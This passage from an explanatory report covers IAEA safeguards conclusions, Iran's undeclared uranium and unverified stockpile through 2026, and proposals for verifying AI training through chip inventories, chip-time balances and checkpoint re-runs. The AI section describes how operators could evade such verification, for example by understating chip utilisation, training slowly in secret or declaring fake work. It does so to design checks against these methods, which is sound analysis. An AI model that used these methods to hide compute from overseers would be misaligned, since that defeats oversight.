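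When the IAEA decides which steps to prioritize, it considers how many routes each step could serve and how close the step is to material that a State could readily use in a weapon. For example, a secret reprocessing plant would serve both this route and any route that began with stolen spent fuel, so a search for one covers several routes at once. The IAEA considers only what the State could do technically, without judging whether the State wants to do it, and leaves out building the weapon itself.

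Staff then choose measures for each objective and combine them in a plan for that State, the State-level approach. They take six factors into account:

- the State's type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion that the IAEA has drawn about it
- its nuclear plants, materials and technical skills
- the capabilities of its national or regional accounting system
- whether the IAEA can use methods such as remote monitoring and unannounced inspections there
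- how well the State cooperates, for example by reporting on time and helping to resolve anomalies
- the IAEA's past experience of working in the State

For example, the IAEA may be able to carry out joint inspections with a national authority that has its own measuring equipment and inspects plants itself.

### Two different conclusions

If the IAEA finds no sign that a State has diverted declared material, it can conclude that the declared material stayed in peaceful use. It draws the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, only if it also finds no sign of undeclared material or activities.

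To receive the broader conclusion, a State must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA must have done enough verification work, evaluated all the information it has, and dealt with every anomaly, question and inconsistency. Its staff must judge that nothing they found amounts to a safeguards concern. They must repeat this assessment every year, and a State can lose the conclusion.

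The figures for 2025 come from the agency's annual statement, as elbalad.news reported it.

| States with a comprehensive agreement | Number | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| No protocol in force | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
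| Original small quantities protocol | 11 | None |

These rows cover 181 of the 182 States with comprehensive agreements. The remaining State is Iran, where the IAEA could not draw any conclusion about material previously declared at several plants.

A State can be among the 63 in the second row without being under suspicion. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for Ukraine in the past but could not do so for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency found no indication of a proliferation concern there.

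An evaluation has no fixed length. The IAEA's board approved the model protocol in May 1997 and the agency drew its first broader conclusion in 1999, so the first evaluation took less than three years. The United Arab Emirates waited about twelve years after its protocol entered into force in December 2010. Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* reports that the country received the broader conclusion for the fourth year in a row in the report for 2025, so the first was for 2022.

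Most of the 63 have also waited a long time. In March 2019, 128 States with comprehensive agreements already had a protocol in force, and only ten more had one by the end of 2025. So at least 53 of the 63 have had a protocol for more than six years.

The number of States waiting has grown too, from 54 in 2014 to 63 in 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 74 States had the broader conclusion for 2023, including Lesotho for the first time. The IAEA added Morocco in 2024, which brought the total to 75, and the total did not change in 2025. Lesotho has no nuclear industry, so the size of a country's nuclear programme can't be the only cause of delay. A small national authority may take years to produce complete declarations, and the IAEA may have more urgent work elsewhere.

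### What the broader conclusion permits

Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a State, it can inspect some of the State's declared plants less often. It calls the resulting mix of measures integrated safeguards.

In an article for the Arms Control Association, Laura Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium. If the IAEA is satisfied that the State has no secret plant for reprocessing the spent fuel, it can reduce inspections at the reactor from four a year to one. It also no longer has to pursue every objective on every route each year, and can concentrate on the most sensitive material.

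The IAEA partly makes up for the missing visits with unannounced inspections. At the end of 2013 it had arrangements for these at 50 plants in 23 States, and 278 camera and radiation monitoring systems were sending data to it remotely. By then it had also written State-level approaches for 53 States under integrated safeguards, and it finished updating them in 2016, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit.

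In 2014 the agency gave these figures for its spending:

| Group of States | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|
| 53 under integrated safeguards | 75% | About 50% |
| 54 with a protocol but no broader conclusion | 2% | 8% |
| 55 with only a comprehensive agreement | 2% | More than 20% |

The IAEA cites the first row as evidence of greater efficiency. The comparison is rough because inspection costs depend on the type of plant as well as the amount of material. The last group also included Iran, which took up an unusually large amount of inspectors' time.

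### From "no indication" to "none exists"

The broader conclusion is partly an inference from what the IAEA did not find. Whether that inference is sound depends on how likely the agency was to find something if it was there.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise. Let p be the probability, before the evaluation, that a State has an undeclared programme, and let d be the chance that the IAEA would detect signs of one. If the IAEA finds nothing, the probability that the State has a programme anyway is:

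p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 5% and d is 60%. Among 1,000 such States, 50 would have a secret programme and 950 would not. The IAEA would detect 30 of the 50 and miss 20. If it eventually cleared all 950 innocent States, it would find no indication in 970 States, and 20 of those, or about 2%, would have a programme. The evaluation would therefore reduce the probability from 5% to about 2%, which is useful but well short of proof.

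Both inputs are invented, and the result changes a lot with them:

| Probability before the evaluation | 20% chance of detection | 60% chance of detection | 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 9.1% | 2.4% |

If the IAEA has a 20% chance of detecting a hidden plant, finding none hardly changes the initial estimate of the probability that one exists. The broader conclusion should therefore greatly reassure people who think the IAEA usually finds hidden plants, but only slightly those who think it rarely does.

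The IAEA doesn't publish a value for d or p. It can use its sample size to calculate the chance of detecting a loss of declared material, but it has no list of hidden plants to sample from. The agency wrote in 2014 that it would specify its level of effort against undeclared activities only "in more general terms". It could hardly estimate p without judging a State's intentions, which it excludes from its path analysis. Governments have to choose both values themselves, and a State's worried neighbour may choose very different ones from its ally.

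Several years of clean results are much stronger evidence than one only if each year brings a new chance of detection. If the IAEA had an independent 60% chance of detecting a secret programme each year, five years without any sign of one would reduce a 5% probability that it exists to about 0.05%. But the reason for missing a plant one year often still applies the next. If the plant is underground and nobody outside the programme knows about it, the fifth evaluation may add almost nothing to the first, and the probability stays near the 2% it reached after the first year. Syria's uranium metal stayed hidden through years of investigation, which shows that repeated searches can fail for the same reason. The case does not show that a broader conclusion was wrong, because Syria never had one.

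Rockwood gives an example where the inference was right. In early 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it could not prove that Iraq had no revived nuclear weapons programme, but that it had looked for signs of one and found none. Iraq did not have one. However, the inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq than an Additional Protocol gives them, so they were probably much more likely to detect a programme than in an ordinary evaluation.

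No State is publicly known to have run a secret weapons programme while it held the broader conclusion. This record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because it would look the same if such programmes existed and stayed hidden. States that accept the protocol may also be less likely to cheat, which would make the record look good even if the IAEA's methods were poor.

### The dispute over fair treatment

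The IAEA first used the term "State-level concept" in its report on safeguards for 2004, and for years it caused little argument. In 2012 Russia challenged the concept, and other governments shared some of its concerns. *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes several years of exchanges between IAEA staff and member States, and says the concept was still a subject of debate.

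Besides the legal objections to searching for undeclared material, the critics feared that IAEA staff would make political judgements about States. Under the old criteria, a government could compare its inspections with a neighbour's and see whether the IAEA treated both alike. If staff adapted the inspections to each country, they might be more lenient with some governments than with others. Critics also wanted clearer definitions of the terms, and some asked why the staff could introduce the concept without the board's approval.

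The staff's first, 11-page reply in August 2013 did not end the dispute. Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013), a blog post by a critic of the concept, welcomed many States' objections to mentioning it in that year's General Conference resolution. The IAEA then held six technical meetings with member States and published its much longer supplement in August 2014.

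In these two documents, the agency argued that the list of six factors was complete and excluded politics, and that staff assessed the factors objectively. It said that staff would follow the same procedures for all States with the same type of agreement, that committees would review their work, and that staff would consult each State about the approach used for that State. It also said that the concept would give the IAEA no new rights of access.

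These protections against bias are reasonable, but IAEA staff still have to use judgement. Anyone can check what kind of agreement a State has, but how well it cooperates is more debatable, especially if it sends its reports on time but argues about every visit. Staff also have to decide which routes to weapon material to prioritise. The State-level approaches are internal documents, and the IAEA discusses only the relevant parts with the State concerned, so a State that suspects unequal treatment cannot compare its approach with another State's.

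Part of the disagreement is about what equal treatment means. The IAEA promises every State the same procedure, which can mean one inspection a year at a reactor in one country and four at an identical reactor in another. Critics who want the same number of inspections everywhere will call this discrimination, but equal numbers would force the IAEA to ignore what it knows about the rest of each country, as it did in Iraq before 1991. Explaining more openly why treatment differs would answer the critics better than making inspections uniform. Even the European Union, which supports the concept, asked the IAEA in June 2026 for more information about how it develops and applies the State-level approaches.

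### Whether fewer inspections weaken the accounts

Integrated safeguards could also be criticized for the opposite reason, that the IAEA trusts some States too much. It gives up counting and measuring checks on declared material because of a conclusion about undeclared material, which it can't count or measure.

Spent fuel shows the problem most clearly, because one inspection a year is enough only if the State has no secret reprocessing plant. If the IAEA has missed such a plant, it will have reduced its checks where they matter most. The State could remove spent fuel soon after an annual inspection and have almost a year to extract the plutonium, compared with the three months that the timeliness goal allows. Iraq planned something similar with its research reactor fuel in 1990.

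Random visits reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Suppose a State has ten reactors, and the IAEA replaces 40 routine inspections a year with one annual inspection of each reactor and four surprise visits to different reactors chosen at random. If the State takes fuel from one reactor before the first surprise visit, there is a 40% chance that one of the four will be to that reactor. Otherwise, inspectors may not notice the loss until the reactor's next annual inspection, unless a camera or seal reveals it first.

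Fewer inspections also produce less evidence for the next year's evaluation. A mistaken broader conclusion could therefore help sustain itself, because the IAEA would have fewer chances to find signs of the mistake.

The IAEA replies that it still bases its conclusions about declared material mainly on material accounting, and that it still concentrates on plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It also reports that random inspections have let it cover more of the material at plants that handle powder, liquid or gas. That is plausible, but the reply is weaker for spent fuel, where the IAEA makes fewer visits mainly because it assumes there is no hidden reprocessing plant.

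The trade could still be worthwhile if the IAEA used the time it saved to look for hidden plants. In the example with a 5% starting probability, raising the chance of detection from 60% to 80% would cut the remaining probability of a secret programme from about 2% to about 1%. But the agency also needs that time to keep up with routine work. In the five years before the 2014 document, the amount of material under safeguards grew by 14% and the IAEA took on 136 more facilities and other locations, without a matching increase in resources. At least some of the time saved at old reactors therefore probably went to inspecting new declared plants.

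## Iran's undeclared sites and unverified uranium stockpile

The IAEA cannot currently confirm that Iran's nuclear declarations are either correct or complete. Inspectors have found traces of uranium at sites Iran never declared, and since June 2025 they have been unable to check its declared stockpile of enriched uranium.

Under a 2015 agreement with six other countries, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67% uranium-235. In January 2016 it began applying an Additional Protocol without ratifying it. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the protocol and modified Code 3.1, which requires early notice of new plants. It started enriching uranium to 60% the same year.

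### Uranium at undeclared places

While the protocol still applied, inspectors used complementary access to take samples at Turquzabad in 2019 and at Varamin and Marivan in 2020. The IAEA (2025) reports that they found man-made uranium particles at all three. A fourth place under investigation, Lavisan-Shian, had already been extensively cleared.

The IAEA's board asked for a full assessment in November 2024, and Director General Rafael Grossi delivered it on 31 May 2025 as GOV/2025/25. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) summarize the report's main conclusions. Iran replied three days later in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

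| Place | The IAEA's conclusion | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s | The city took the land for a road, and the IAEA closed the matter in 2004 |
| Varamin | Part of the same programme, with a pilot plant from 1999 to 2003 | A sodium sulphate works that closed in 2004, possibly contaminated by saboteurs |
| Marivan | Part of the same programme | A former mine where workers disposed of old munitions |
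| Turquzabad | A store for the programme's material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018 | Warehouses and a scrap yard, contaminated by saboteurs |

The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It did not include Marivan in that conclusion, although inspectors had found particles there.

Iran objects that the case rests on documents and photographs from Israel, which it accuses of forging them. This is a reasonable concern about the photographs of alleged neutron detectors at Marivan, but a weaker objection to the particles, because the IAEA's own inspectors collected them. Sabotage could explain particles in a warehouse, but Iran would have to show who planted them, when and how. In 2003 Iran gave the IAEA a testable explanation, that imported centrifuge parts were contaminated, and samples from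 Pakistan largely supported it. This time Iran offered more information about a sabotage network, but the IAEA did not find its answers technically credible.

The IAEA also reported that particles from Turquzabad matched some from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, where it had found a discrepancy in the uranium accounts. Iran denies that any material was missing there and says the laboratory's uranium stayed under IAEA seal from 2003 until another plant dissolved it. Neither side could explain the origin of some uranium enriched up to 18%.

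These conclusions are mostly about work that ended more than twenty years ago. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* notes that the IAEA found "no credible indications" of an undeclared structured programme still under way. But Grossi told the board in June 2025 that the agency could not determine whether material from the old programme was still outside safeguards (IAEA, 2025). The completeness of Iran's declaration is therefore still in doubt.

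### The finding of non-compliance

On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It separately found, under the article it had used against North Korea in 1993, that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion.

The IAEA's statute provides for the board to report non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, but the board did not do so immediately. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* explains that a referral needed a second resolution, as it had when the board found Iran non-compliant in 2005 and referred the case in February 2006. The interval gives the State time to correct the non-compliance and other governments time to negotiate with it.

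On the day of the finding, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan. If Iran had applied modified Code 3.1, inspectors would have had the design information while Iran was still planning the plant.

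### The declared stock

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 9,040.5 kg in the form of uranium hexafluoride. The last column below shows each weight multiplied by the highest enrichment in its group.

| Enrichment | Uranium | Maximum uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
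| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |

At 25 kg of uranium-235 each, the 440.9 kg amounts to at most 10.6 significant quantities. This is why people often say Iran had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the material further. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the material, and the other 8 kg is an estimate based largely on how the plants had been running.

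Most of the work of enriching this uranium to weapons grade is already done. Producing one significant quantity at 90% takes about 5,400 separative work units from natural uranium, but about 62 from 49 kg of 60% uranium if the plant leaves 20% uranium-235 in its tails. At five units per centrifuge per year, about 150 centrifuges could do the remaining work in a month, ignoring start-up time. The IAEA has not been able to check Iran's centrifuge production since February 2021, so it cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

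The stock is also easy to move. Including the fluorine, it weighs about 650 kg without its containers.

### How the attacks ended verification

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

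The attacks affected seven plants that held nuclear material, out of the 22 plants Iran had declared. The IAEA says it has lost continuity of knowledge there. On 30 July, after the one-month timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium had passed, the agency told Iran that verification was overdue.

An attack can damage cameras and bury containers. It also gives a State that expects another strike an innocent reason to move its uranium and keep the new location secret, but a State planning to make weapons would do the same. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Workers might have been repairing the entrance, protecting the uranium or taking it away. The IAEA asked to check the stock, but Iran refused access.

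The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium remains at one site. Even if that is right, as much as 240 kg, or nearly six significant quantities, would still be unaccounted for.

### From Cairo to the Security Council

On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran promised a report on the bombed plants and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time". Inspectors returned to some undamaged plants, including the Tehran research reactor, and Iran said there had been 11 inspections between late August and 11 November. Iran did not deliver the report or let inspectors into the bombed plants.

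On 20 November the board asked Grossi to report every quarter on Iran's uranium stock and centrifuges. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 the agency warned that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

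The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, starting a longer war. All inspections stopped until June, when they resumed at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA withheld its conclusion for 2025 on several Iranian plants, as it had warned.

The Iranian news site Tabnak has published a Persian text of Grossi's latest report, which describes a short-lived agreement between the United States and Iran that summer. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran's enriched uranium could be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. President Donald Trump declared it over on 8 July.

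On 9 September, the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The original finding concerned the undeclared sites, but by then the board had also told Iran to declare its remaining uranium and let inspectors verify it. The Council can impose sanctions, but Russia and China can veto them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

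Grossi's report of 13 November said that inspectors had not had access to any plant except Bushehr, and the board discussed it the following week. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

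### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. The IAEA answers that no circumstances allow a State to suspend its safeguards agreement. The agency has the stronger legal position because the model agreement has no exception for war. A State may withdraw from the NPT if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but Iran has not done so.

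Fighting or a collapsed tunnel could still make a particular inspection temporarily impossible. Such obstacles would not excuse Iran from sending a written report, which it could do without admitting anyone to a bombed site. They also don't explain why inspectors can visit Bushehr, where an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, but not undamaged laboratories in Tehran.

Iran's security argument is harder to answer. A useful report would have to give the uranium's location, and Iran fears its enemies would use it to choose targets. Iran points out that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and that Iran says the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his inspectors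 would try to protect confidential information. He cannot guarantee that nobody will leak it, or that the United States and Israel will not strike again.

The IAEA has offered to adapt its procedures. In February 2026 it offered to examine the new Isfahan plant's design in Tehran, at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, if Iran did not want this done at the plant. In October Grossi suggested returning to the Cairo agreement, and in November he proposed "technical and gradual measures". These would let Iran start with less sensitive places, but inspectors would eventually have to see the uranium.

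Iran also says that the IAEA blames the victim. Grossi did tell the board on the first day of the 2025 attacks that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and he recalled earlier resolutions in which IAEA members called such attacks violations of international law, but Iran wants an explicit condemnation of the countries responsible. Whether or not this demand is justified, meeting it would not show inspectors where the uranium is.

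### What the IAEA's wording means

In November 2026 Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". He did not say that Iran had diverted any. His statement would be true whether all 440.9 kg lay untouched in a tunnel, bombs had destroyed part of it, or Iran had moved some to a secret enrichment plant.

The board's June 2025 finding sounds almost the same as the November statement, but the doubt behind it came from the undeclared sites. Inspectors had by then verified nearly all of the 60% uranium. The November statement is about declared material that inspectors can no longer see. If they found all of it, they could withdraw that statement, but they would still not know what had happened to the material from Turquzabad.

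Inspectors cannot check the stockpile, so the absence of any sign of diversion is hardly evidence either way. People may still draw inferences from Iran's refusal to allow access, but an honest government under threat of bombing might refuse too.

### Restoring the balance

Iran would first have to send the IAEA the special report, the accounting reports it has missed and new design information for the damaged plants. The IAEA could compare these with its own estimate for 13 June 2025, which would serve as the opening inventory. The reports would also have to cover 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium hexafluoride whose location the IAEA does not know.

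Inspectors would then need safe routes into the sites. They would face unstable tunnels, unexploded bombs and uranium hexafluoride, which forms toxic hydrogen fluoride in moist air. They would check each plant's layout and look for routes someone could have used to remove material.

Inspectors could verify intact containers fairly easily with their usual methods, but broken containers would be much harder. If 100 kg of the 60% enriched uranium had leaked into rubble, the rubble would contain 60 kg of uranium-235. If inspectors could measure that with the 25% uncertainty that the IAEA expects for stored waste, the standard deviation would be 15 kg and the minimum detectable loss about 49 kg, nearly two significant quantities. Inspectors might therefore recover most of the stock and still be unable to rule out the loss of enough for a weapon.

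They would also have to find out whether Iran had enriched any uranium since the attacks, which would require operating records, measurements of the feed and tails, and a new count of centrifuges, including any at the Isfahan plant they have never seen. To settle the older question, they would need the wider access that Iran ended in 2021 and evidence of where the containers from Turquzabad went.

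## Declaring AI training and checking the declaration

Inspectors who reached Iran's enriched uranium could weigh it, but anyone checking AI training in a similar way would first have to decide what to measure.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. To train a model, a company runs huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusts the weights after each batch. The company can then use the finished model to answer requests, which engineers call inference. The largest models need thousands of specialised AI chips for both training and inference.

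### What would take the place of nuclear material

Most proposals would have States declare their AI chips and their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) started from a framework the IAEA uses and, like the IAEA, ask whether declarations are correct and complete.

An AI developer needs compute, data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and water. A dataset or an algorithm takes up very little space, and electricity and water have many other users. High-end AI chips have few uses outside large-scale AI, and thousands of them fill a large building, so an inspector can count them without prying into much else. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that governments can also restrict who gets the chips. This is easier because so few companies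 make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features.

Chips and compute would need different kinds of accounts, as fuel assemblies and plutonium powder do, because inspectors can count chips exactly but can only estimate compute.

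The table lists what a full declaration might contain, based on Baker and colleagues' requirements and the reports that States already send to the IAEA.

| Entry | What it would list | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Type, number, owner and location of AI chips | Initial report |
| Chip movements | Purchases, transfers, failures and scrapping | Inventory change report |
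| Data-centre design | Layout, power supply, cooling and network | Design information questionnaire |
| Large training runs | Code, data, saved copies of the weights, dates and total FLOP | None |
| Use of chip-time | Hours spent on training, inference, other work and idling | Material balance report |

Baker and colleagues would apply these duties only to organisations with thousands of high-end chips, which would spare universities and small companies.

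The entry on training runs would contain a company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking it on computers that both sides have secured. The company would load its weights and code, and the verifier would run agreed tests and receive only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". The locations of data centres are less commercially sensitive, but an enemy could use them to choose targets. Iran has the same fear about the location of its uranium. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

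Verifiers would have to establish four things:

- The company trained and ran its models in the way it declared.
- The declared work obeyed the agreed rules.
- The company did not use its declared chips for anything else.
- Nobody had a large undeclared stock of chips, which is a separate search problem.

Rules about what is allowed matter more for AI training than for nuclear accounting. A non-nuclear-weapon State may enrich uranium to 60% if it declares the material and keeps it in peaceful use. An AI agreement might ban some training runs, so a company could declare a run accurately and still be in breach.

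### Who would keep the accounts

An AI agreement could copy the nuclear reporting chain, which runs from operator to national authority to international body. No such chain exists for AI, but a few laws require parts of a declaration. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes the two thresholds that apply in the European Union, and Ansari describes a US federal order that is no longer in force.

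| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, as an indication | Keep technical documentation, including the compute used | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Since 2 August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information, report critical safety incidents | Since 1 January 2026 |
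| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations for a model, or 10²⁰ a second for a cluster | Report large training runs and computing clusters | October 2023 to January 2025 |

The EU rules come closest to a declaration of training runs. But they apply to models that companies put on the European market, and the Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, which may matter most for an international agreement. California's law requires developers to explain how they manage severe risks, but does not require an inventory of chips. The federal order did require reporting on large clusters, so when it ended, the United States lost the closest thing it had to a chip declaration.

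Ansari examined the EU law, the federal order and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and found that all three relied on companies' self-reported figures. None of the governments had set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

Cloud companies, which rent out chips, could supply some of the missing evidence. They already record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. A regulator could compare these records with the customer's declaration, much as the IAEA matches an exporter's report with an importer's. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes identity checks on cloud customers, alongside readings from the chips and audits of data centres. However, billing records don't cover a company that owns its chips, and a customer could split a training run among several providers.

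A national authority would also share a weakness with nuclear authorities, because it could catch a dishonest company but would not expose its own government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect governments to be closely involved in the largest AI projects. An international verifier would therefore need its own measurements.

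The opening inventory would be hard to get right, as it was in South Africa. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming companies. The remaining 3.4 million or so belonged to a mix of smaller known owners and unknown ones. Governments could find more by ordering owners and dealers to report, but some chips have changed hands several times, and smugglers have falsified shipping papers.

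### A balance of chip-time

Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that inspectors want to account for 90 days of work. (All the figures in this example are invented for illustration.) Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their maximum speed. The most the centre could do is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

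This is about 31 times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. To find out where it went, inspectors could draw up a balance like the one for plutonium:

unexplained chip-time = available chip-time − declared work − documented idle time

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 2,160 hours) | 216 million |
| Declared training run | 180 million |
| Declared inference and other work | 20 million |
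| Documented repairs and idle time | 14 million |
| Unexplained | 2 million |

Two million chip-hours at 40% of full speed is about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold. As with material unaccounted for (MUF), whether the gap is significant depends on the measurement error. If the standard deviation is 1% of the total, or 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the gap is unremarkable. By the 3.29 rule for plutonium plants, the smallest undeclared use that inspectors could expect to detect would be about 10²⁵ FLOP. The measurement error of one data centre over one quarter could therefore hide a training run that just reached the EU threshold.

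An error as low as 1% would be hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues note that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

The operator could also train a secret model slowly, saving the weights after each session and continuing later. If this training took 1% of the centre's capacity each quarter, it would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If the inspectors' estimates had the same bias every quarter, the annual total would not reveal the secret training, just as a year of small losses might go unnoticed at Rokkasho.

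Understating the chips' efficiency would hide far more. If the operator declares 40% utilisation but achieves 44%, it can finish the declared training run in about 164 million chip-hours instead of 180 million. That leaves 16 million chip-hours, enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of secret work. The balance would still close, so inspectors who only counted hours would find nothing wrong.

Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this. The first is to assume that the operator works efficiently and allow only as many chip-hours as the declared run should have needed. If inspectors assumed 50% utilisation, they would allow 144 million chip-hours. An honest operator that managed only 40% would have to explain another 36 million. Inspectors could help it improve its software, but they would be giving away technical knowledge.

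Inspectors could instead put meters on the chips and estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. The conversion depends on the type of calculation, the movement of data, and the chips' temperature and age. Chips also repeat some calculations during training because this can be quicker than storing the results, so they perform more operations than the model needs. Someone cheating could pass off secret work as these repeated calculations.

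The third method compares changes in power use and network traffic over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might find a way to do the declared work faster while imitating the expected pattern, and they call for research into whether this is possible.

An operator could also fill the gap with false work, by declaring the same job twice or submitting code with calculations it never ran. This resembles recording stolen plutonium as waste. Inspectors can look for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues think calculations with no useful purpose would be harder to catch.

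### Checking a declared training run

Inspectors could start by counting chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they visit data centres, compare the chips with the declared inventory and install cameras to show that none are removed. These checks need access to the sites but no new technology. They would establish how much computing a site could do, but not what it used its chips for.

Nuclear inspectors can often find traces of past work, such as the uranium particles at Natanz. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited calculations leave no physical traces that inspectors could use to tell them apart. Verifiers therefore need records made during the work, and some way to show that nobody altered them.

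In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a scheme for checking declarations of AI training, and later work has built on it. Chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. The developer would later hand over an account of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether the hashes from a sample of chips matched that account.

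**Repeating parts of the training.** Developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. A verifier could choose a checkpoint at random, rerun the training from there with the declared code and data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Suppose the run in the example has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the verifier repeats 20 of them. If the developer had faked 100 segments, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Repeating the 20 segments would take 3.6 million chip-hours, which is 30 days on 5,000 similar chips.

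A developer could instead join the first half of one genuine run to the second half of another. Only one segment would then be false, and a sample of 20 would have a 2% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues would therefore add tests of every segment that need little compute, such as checking for sudden jumps in the weights. The verifier could also require the training data to be in random order and check that the model has memorized its most recent training data best. Baker and colleagues report that experiments by Choi and colleagues in 2023 supported some of these tests, but that few people had tried them.

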